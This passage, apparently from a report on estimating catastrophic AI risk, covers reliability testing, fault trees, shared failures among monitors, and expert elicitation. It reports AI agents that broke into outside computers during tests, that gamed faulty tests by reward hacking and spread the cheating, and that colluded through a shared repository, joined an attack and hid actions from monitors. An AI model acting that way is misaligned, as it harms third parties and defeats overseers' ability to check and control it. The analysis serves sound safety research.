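An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, one who starts at 90% needs a quarter as many, and one who starts at 95% needs none. With a high prior, most of the final confidence comes from whatever justified that prior, such as tests of a simple backup system that can stop the car. Even a 90% prior would only cut the test for a rate of one failure per billion hours from about 340,000 years to 85,000. No amount of failure-free driving would justify a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor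 has stated no belief about rates below it.

A changed car can need more testing than the original did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the original. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. Moving the same car to a new city has the same effect.

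More recent work has found other problems with using operating records as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free runs in an old setting raised confidence about a new one only from 84% to 90%. More runs would add little, because the assessor's prior beliefs determine where the confidence levels off. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even cautious use of such records could produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

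According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), if an assessor allows that the tests may not be independent, a conservative estimate of confidence in the system rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. One possible explanation is that thousands of passes in a row are also what you would expect if every test were nearly the same.

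*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that some of the confidence has to come from elsewhere because no practical test is long enough. The other option is to build confidence during deployment. Bishop and colleagues proposed confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a few vehicles, to limit the harm a bad design could do, and uses each period of safe driving to justify a somewhat larger fleet. This suits cars because the danger grows with miles driven and because the company and the regulator can still stop deployment after a crash, terrible as it is.

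### When the evidence is an argument

If testing cannot reach a very low rate, a developer can try to argue for one from theory. But an argument can be wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what that does to the answer. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability people care about is

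P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk.

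A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals checked biomedical papers as carefully as the leading ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The mistake can be in the background theory, in the model built from it, or in the arithmetic. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without including the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

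The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster when the reassuring analysis fails, which can rarely be measured. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, hardly different from the report's figure. A related objection to Ord and colleagues is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. So the formula matters most for activities people already have a specific reason to fear.

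Another objection, that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported, is reasonable for moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues show that even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, the estimate in their example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

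### The atmosphere and the colliders

In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that such a reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security News Wire offers these calculations as a model for how the AI industry should handle extreme claims.

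The physicists concluded that ignition was impossible, so P(X|A) was zero. The remaining risk at Trinity was all in the second term, the chance that they had made a mistake multiplied by the chance of ignition if they had. Physicists in the same field made a serious mistake in 1954. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

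An error of that size would have mattered to the atmosphere calculation only if the gap between the energy released and the energy lost had been small enough for the error to close it. A conclusion with a wide margin can hold despite many mistakes in the argument, which is a good reason to report the margin too. The physicists could work out a margin because the question came down to comparing two quantities. Homeland Security News Wire says that their discipline transfers to any technology. Their willingness to investigate does, but nobody has found two quantities whose comparison would settle whether an advanced AI system could escape control.

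Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people had a similar fear that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into strange matter. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given an error were only one in a million, this would add 3 in a billion to the risk, more than the published limit.

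The main evidence was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, often at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. This amounts to a failure-free test far longer than any that people could run. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark, who later proposed the Compton constant, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, any observers would still be on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Their correction depends on a model of how planets form, so it could also be wrong.

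Physicists used a stronger structure to address the worry that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create dangerous black holes. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, known physics suggests they would keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have been making the same kind of charged black hole throughout the Earth's history, and the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument matters only if the first two fail, so P(not A) is much smaller for the three combined than for any one alone.

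Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think the safety report should settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. If the combined argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. That may be right if the physics is right, but it describes the real risk only if the chance that the physics is wrong is similarly tiny.

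The same arithmetic applies to a developer who argues that an AI model meets an annual ceiling of one in a million. If a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, then even with no other source of risk, the chance that the argument is flawed can be at most 1 in 10,000. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, would meet that limit. But if the same team wrote both from the same assumptions, they could fail together, like the separately written programs in the software experiments.

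### The assumptions that frontier AI breaks

Testing measures a fixed system, but frontier AI developers replace their models every few months and change the surrounding instructions, tools and filters between releases. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if an assessor were 80% sure an update was no worse than the original, the update would need more evidence than the original did. It is hard to be even 80% sure of this when a new model is better at hacking or biology than the last one.

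Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that tests in one environment cannot predict a program's reliability in another. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered, and attackers change their methods once a defence works. If a model could tell a test from real use and behaved differently in each, even an otherwise realistic test would not reliably predict its failure rate in use.

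Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help much either. If AI systems hold 3.65 trillion conversations in a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of less than one catastrophe per trillion conversations. Multiplied by the number of conversations, that is three catastrophes a year, the same bound that one year without a catastrophe gives. Testing works better for a single safeguard with a modest target. But if the target allows an attacker to succeed only 1 time in 5 million, testers would need 15 million realistic attacks without a success, which is more than skilled people can produce by hand. Researchers can also estimate how often a language model produces some rare outputs without observing one, but they would still need to know how often such an output leads to catastrophe.

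The other assumption is that people survive the failures and learn from them. Downer argues that airlines became safe largely this way, and confidence bootstrapping depends on the same assumption. A developer can rely on it for AI failures that stay small, such as a model deleting a customer's files, by releasing the model to a few users and expanding gradually. The assumption does not hold where the first failure would be the catastrophe, especially if the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how many people use it. For human extinction, even a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about colliders, anyone still able to check the record would find that extinction had not happened, however high the risk had been.

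## Can a fault tree be built for an AI system?

Nobody can test an AI system for millions of years, so a developer who wanted to show that its system met a strict ceiling would have to calculate the rate from smaller failures, as reactor designers do. The tree itself is easy to draw. Suppose a company's AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, attempts something catastrophic once a year, and two AI monitors each miss 1 attempt in 100. These are the same numbers as in the chemical plant example, with the agent in place of the pressure surge, so the tree gives one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

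To rely on that figure, the developer would need a complete list of the ways to reach the catastrophe, a failure rate for each part, a measure of how often the parts fail together, and outcomes to check the result against. In a paper that draws on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe serious gaps in all four.

### Listing the failures

An analyst can list the ways a relief valve fails because the valve does one job in a known place, but a general-purpose model has no single job or fixed setting. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where defenders have detailed catalogues of the steps attackers take. For loss of control, analysts have no past cases to build scenarios from.

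An AI system can also develop failure modes that did not exist when the analyst drew the tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares this to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Participants in the workshop concluded that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the routes to harm. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a regulator's limit, but showing that it meets the limit requires an upper bound. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in a million years. If the routes in a model add up to one in 100,000 years, and the estimates for those routes are not too high, the system breaks the limit whatever the analyst left out. If they add up to one in 2 million years, a single missing route could still put the true rate over the limit.

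A recent case shows how a developer can miss a route to failure. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the permitted systems.

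A careful analyst could have listed "test network left open", but the models' next actions were harder to foresee. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic then reran the model from points within the incident, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

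Even after the incidents, the cause was hard to place on a fault tree. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were biased towards continuing in their reasoning and reckless about the consequences. It could not find a single root cause in their training. Investigators with complete transcripts had moved much of the blame from the network to the model within two months.

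### Failure rates for the parts

Engineers can estimate how often a power grid fails by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a model's inner workings come from a process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, so developers don't assemble it from components they designed. The smallest unit with a failure rate is therefore usually the whole model, along with the filters, monitors and network barriers around it.

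A developer could try to measure the whole model's failure rate directly, but that rate may depend heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The agents could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code that passed the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In another of his 17 experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given one extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

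The sentence did not change the model or the rule against cheating. A valve's failure rate also varies with temperature and maintenance, but engineers know which conditions matter and can test the valve under those conditions. Nobody has a list of the sentences that make a model six or seven times more likely to break a rule.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. But in Anthropic's simulation of the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Either kind of rate could go into a fault tree, and they differ by a factor of more than 20 million. The low rate depends on how rarely the situation arises, which may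 change as companies give agents longer tasks and more access. The high rates come from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how well they carry over to the real world.

Ordinary AI tests don't supply all the probabilities a fault tree needs. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Testers can measure how often a particular attack gets past a particular filter. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat a 30% success rate in such a test as partial evidence about one step, and an assessor would then have to adjust that rate for the differences between the test and real use.

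### When safeguards fail together

The figure of once in 10,000 years assumes that the two monitors fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each monitor's failures have a common cause that makes both monitors fail. Each monitor still misses 10 attempts in 1,000, so testing either one alone would not reveal the shared failures. Of those 10 misses, 1 is shared and the other 9 are independent.

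```
BOTH MONITORS FAIL: 1.081 in 1,000
 |
OR
 |-- One fault defeats both: 1 in 1,000
 |
 |-- AND
      |-- First monitor fails by itself: 9 in 1,000
      |-- Second monitor fails by itself: 9 in 1,000
```

With one attempt a year, the catastrophe now happens about once in 930 years, roughly 11 times as often as before. More than 90% of the risk comes from the shared fault. The table shows the result for other shares, assuming that a shared fault defeats every monitor.

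| Share of failures with a common cause | Two monitors | Three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third monitor makes the system 100 times safer if the monitors fail independently, but hardly safer if a tenth of each monitor's failures are common to all of them. With any number of monitors of this quality, reaching one catastrophe in a million years would require that at most 1 in 10,000 failures be shared.

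It is very hard to show by testing that the monitors fail independently. By the rule of three, testers would have to see 30,000 failures of one monitor without the others failing too. Since a monitor fails 1 time in 100, this would take 3 million attempts, the same number needed to test all the monitors together with no fault tree. The tree saves work only if the developer has some other reason to believe that the monitors fail independently. In a chemical plant, the reason might be that one safeguard relies on a spring and the other is an electronic system with its own battery.

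AI companies often use models to monitor models, but two copies of one model don't work well together as safeguards. They have the same weights, so an input that fools one is likely to fool the other. Different instructions and the randomness in a model's output make the copies somewhat independent, but nobody knows how much. The same problem arises when a model guards a copy of itself, because the guard will tend to accept the same bad reasons as the copy. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on an Anthropic study of groups of agents, describes how one agent's bad decision can spread quickly because similar models reason in similar ways, which creates single points of failure.

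A guard's failures can depend on the agent's even when the guard is not a copy of the agent. When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents described above, its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Using a different model as the monitor might not have helped, since the agent's mistake was in the evidence the monitor relied on.

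The largest known case of unexpected dependence between agents is the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of investigators sent to OpenAI by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them fully from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, which OpenAI had not set up to keep its users apart. Some agents noticed traces of the others there and began to leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

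An analyst who drew a fault tree for this test would probably have treated each agent's run as a separate trial, much as an analyst might have treated Fukushima's 13 generators as separate machines. But the repository was a common cause linking the runs, as the tsunami was for the generators. The agents also interfered with one of the records that a monitor would use. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though always on a small scale. The figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

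The case is weaker evidence that contact with other agents corrupts honest ones. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many cheated because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests.

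Vaid's experiments separate these explanations because he controlled what each agent saw. When agents in a team could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. An analyst who used the 7% rate for agents working alone and assumed independence would estimate about a 1 in 200 chance that two particular agents both cheat. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, the chance is about 1 in 15. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

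In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would look like an excellent failure rate on a fault tree, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats on the team's record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

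Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so he shows that cheating can spread but not how often it would start in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case that started on its own. An agent working on mathematical proofs found a loophole in the program that checked them and recorded it for later use. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof, so other agents found the fraudulent ones when they looked for good techniques.

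Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family. Vaid's results give this some support. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while the OpenAI models he tested often copied. But he also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI one, so a company can't assume that one developer's models will always be the safer choice. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, as the separately written programs did.

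Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although this is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps of an attack become easier together. Analysts could include this dependence in the calculation, but 5 inputs form 10 pairs to consider, and 10 inputs form 45. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent these links. They need a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so an event with 10 yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Where there is little data, guessing these probabilities can add more error than assuming independence.

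### Nothing to compare the answer with

If the other inputs were rough but usable, analysts could still correct the tree by comparing its predictions with events. This is how nuclear engineers learned that their failure rates for pumps and valves were about right. According to Jackson and colleagues, this is difficult for catastrophic AI risk because nobody can show that a risk model is valid without observing the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

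An analyst can partly check a fault tree by varying each input and seeing how much the total changes. If doubling one input barely changes the total, an error there matters less. This shows which inputs most need better evidence, but a tree with a missing branch can give a stable total that is still wrong.

Experiments can also test single steps. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking. They can then compare the gain with the figure an analyst used for that step.

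Another proposal is to build several risk models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and have more confidence where they agree. Two models might differ widely on the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which would help a developer decide what to fix. Agreement is weaker support for a claim about the total risk, because the models can share a common cause of error, such as relying on the same experts or leaving out the same route to harm.

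The incidents of 2026 allow a better test of risk models than was possible a year earlier. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend hindcasting, or checking whether a method would have predicted events that have already happened. An analyst could take risk models written before July 2026 and see what probability they gave to a large group of isolated agents joining forces. A few such checks would provide little evidence about extinction, but they could quickly expose a method that repeatedly fails to predict events.

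### Hazard analysis without broken parts

Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. No filter had broken, so a fault tree that lists only broken parts would have missed the attack.

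System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding hazards of this kind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts it to AI. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, gives commands to a process and learns about its state through some kind of sensor. For each command, the analyst asks when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous, and then works out how that could happen.

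In Anthropic's tests, for example, the dangerous command was to start a test while the network was open. Staff could give it because they believed the network was closed and had no reliable signal that it was open. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. An STPA analyst would turn the unsafe command into a requirement, such as checking the connection before every run and stopping the run if the check fails.

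STPA gives a developer a list of requirements and the reasons for them, but no probabilities, so it can't show whether a system causes a catastrophe less than once in a million years. It also depends on the analyst's diagram, and a diagram of OpenAI's test would probably have had no line between the agents. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out their version for a simple arrangement with one controller. They defer work on systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves and systems that nobody in particular controls.

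### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the probabilities but make them coarser. Assessors using their method, PRA for AI, work through a catalogue of a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could damage. For each entry, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm, then place the harm in one of six severity bands and its likelihood in one of nine. The most likely band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers everything rarer than one in a trillion.

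They estimate the likelihood by multiplying along the chain:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

Each step's probability is conditional on the step before, so the formula allows for dependence within a scenario. The bands express uncertainty about each step, but that uncertainty grows when the probabilities are multiplied. If an assessor can only place each of three steps between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell whether the system met it.

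The final report also gives only the highest risk level that the assessors found in each category, not the sum of the scenarios, so that averaging can't hide the worst one. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't show the combined risk. Ten separate scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance have a combined chance of about 1 in 100,000. Comparing the report with a ceiling would require adding the probabilities of the individual scenarios.

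The method gives reviewers a written record of every assumption, which they can challenge and update when the system changes. Wisakanto and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee safety or fully deal with risks that nobody has thought of. They also leave to future research the modelling of failures shared by several AI systems, the area where the evidence from 2026 is most worrying.

### A bowtie for loss of control

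A bowtie diagram puts the bad event in the middle. The left side works as a fault tree, showing the threats that could cause the event and the barriers meant to prevent it. The right side works as an event tree, showing the consequences and the barriers meant to limit them. A bowtie model of losing control of AI, posted in June 2026, has six threats and six consequences. Its analysts gave each threat a starting probability, multiplied it by the chance that all the barriers in its way fail, and added up the six results. They repeated this 1,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges in the expert literature.

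The middle estimate was a 12.8% chance of losing control by 2070, or roughly 1 in 320 per year if the risk is spread evenly. The 90% range was 11.3% to 14.4%, far narrower than the spread of the experts' estimates. This is largely because the simulation drew each input independently, so high draws for some inputs tended to cancel low draws for others. When the analysts raised or lowered the starting probabilities of all six threats together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%.

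The barriers have the common-cause problem too. Limits on computing power are a barrier to three of the six threats, and so are techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned with what people want. If either failed, three threats would become more likely at once, but the model treats the barriers as independent.

The result also depends on the input ranges. Most threats have a starting probability of 5% to 30%, and each preventive barrier has a 30% to 80% chance of failing. Even with the most favourable value for every input, the total is about 1%, so no system could meet a strict ceiling under this model. The threats' starting probabilities affect the model's result most. They came from experts' published estimates, so the 12.8% mainly restates, in a more organised form, what those experts already believed.

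## Can expert judgement supply the missing probabilities?

Most of the bowtie model's inputs came from probabilities that experts had already published. Analysts can instead ask experts specific questions under a fixed procedure, as nuclear analysts do when they lack data on a rare failure. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has developed one of the most detailed versions of this approach for AI.

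### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps. The analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Cybersecurity alone offers about 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps a few that are plausible and that AI is likely to affect. The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

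expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack. Experts estimate each of these chances assuming the previous stage succeeded. In the third step, the analyst sets a baseline for all these numbers, which is their values when attackers get no useful help from AI. The analyst takes most of the baseline from crime statistics, past cases and expert reviewers.

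Steps four and five bring in AI. The analyst picks a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, and ranks its tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate how likely a step in the attack would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and nothing harder. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone can then look up what a new model's benchmark score implies for every factor, without consulting the experts again.

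The last step combines the answers. Each expert gives a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value, and the analyst fits a Beta distribution to them, a flexible curve that runs between 0 and 1. Numbers of attackers and sums of money need a stretched version that runs from a minimum a to a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, the average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from every curve, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. Unlike the bowtie model, this simulation takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, so one expert's pessimism about every step carries through to the total.

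### Ransomware against small companies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In one, a gang of about 10 people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. These are the baseline values, without AI:

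| Input | Most likely | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
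| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives an attempt a 6.4% chance of encrypting files and a 1.9% chance of a payment. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would then collect about 38 ransoms. If each ransom were the roughly $100,000 that these gangs hope for, the total would be $3.8 million a year, not counting the victims' repair costs. The ranges are wide, though. There are 75 attempts a year if the first two rows are both at the low end, and 20,000 if both are at the high end.

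SaferAI recruited human experts to estimate AI's effect on this scenario only. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They worked alone, then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them.

The experts disagreed much less about the chance that a step succeeds than about quantities, such as the number of gangs, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some argued that AI would bring in few new gangs because the barrier to entry isn't technical. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to do without such operations by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. A minority of very high estimates largely determined the resulting average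 for total risk, which was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's should arguably be less sure of them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts followed this pattern by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their estimates from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, whose stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to how unusual the estimates were. Another expert estimated one factor with AI at a third of its baseline without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

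Translating benchmark scores into risk is another weak point. BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks in the study, contains tasks built on real software flaws, which the researchers ranked by difficulty from 1 to 47. The best system with published results had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. The experts' answers therefore describe an AI that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, but this system had solved only two of the first 14 tasks and three much harder ones.

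In the model, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. AI has since improved so much that the study's higher setting, an AI that solves every benchmark task, is probably a better guide to today's risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Besides the scenarios it leaves out, there are two other reasons why this method does not yet give a number to compare with a ceiling on catastrophes. First, its result is an average loss per year, which, like the shorthand that Kaplan and Garrick disliked, does not distinguish steady losses from one rare disaster. The spread of the simulated results doesn't help, because it shows how unsure the experts are about the average, not how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks whose losses come mostly from rare extremes, and they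 recommend modelling those separately.

The other problem is that the method multiplies a baseline, which can be zero. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the researchers would have to pick the number of AI-assisted attackers from scratch. The method therefore works best for crimes that are already common, but a ceiling is mostly needed for events that have never happened.

### A network built around a threshold

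Krystal Jackson and colleagues designed a method for a different question, which is whether a risk has crossed the threshold at which a regulator should act. In their comparison, SaferAI's method follows one attack in detail and treats the defenders as fixed, while theirs uses a Bayesian network to link the main factors that decide the overall level of danger, including what defenders do. Their method estimates the probability that the threat is over the threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

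Suppose a regulator wants to act whenever the chance of AI-assisted attacks costing more than $1 billion in a year exceeds 10%. A very small network might have two causes, whether AI gives attackers real help and how fast defenders repair their software. Experts then fill in a table like this one:

| AI gives real help | Defenders' repairs | Chance that losses exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Slow | 30% |
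| Yes | Fast | 5% |
| No | Slow | 4% |
| No | Fast | 1% |

If the experts also think there is a 40% chance that AI gives real help and a 50% chance that repairs are slow, the overall probability is 8.5%, which is below the threshold. If a new study then shows that AI does give real help, the probability rises to 17.5% and the regulator has to act. If the regulator can make companies repair their software quickly, the probability falls to 5%.

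This suits a regulator better than an average loss, because new evidence changes the answer at once and the network shows which measure would bring the risk back under the threshold. But experts still have to guess the numbers in the table, and an error of about a factor of two in one cell can reverse the decision. If the 30% in the first row should have been 14%, the new study would have raised the probability to only 9.5%, and the regulator would have done nothing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that checking a risk against a threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, though rougher ones may be good enough for choosing between safeguards.

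A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't represent attackers changing their methods when defenders repair a flaw, and defenders responding in turn. It can only describe one moment and has to be replaced often.

### Asking for the total

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without breaking it into parts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to do this for a biological risk. They estimated the annual probability that humans will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

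| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Without further AI progress | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By the median estimates, AI adds about 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. The smaller increase amounts to one extra epidemic every 1,000 years, which is 1,000 times more than a ceiling of one in a million a year would allow. Total risk would have exceeded this ceiling even before AI, since the estimated risk without AI, 0.3% a year, is 3,000 times too high.

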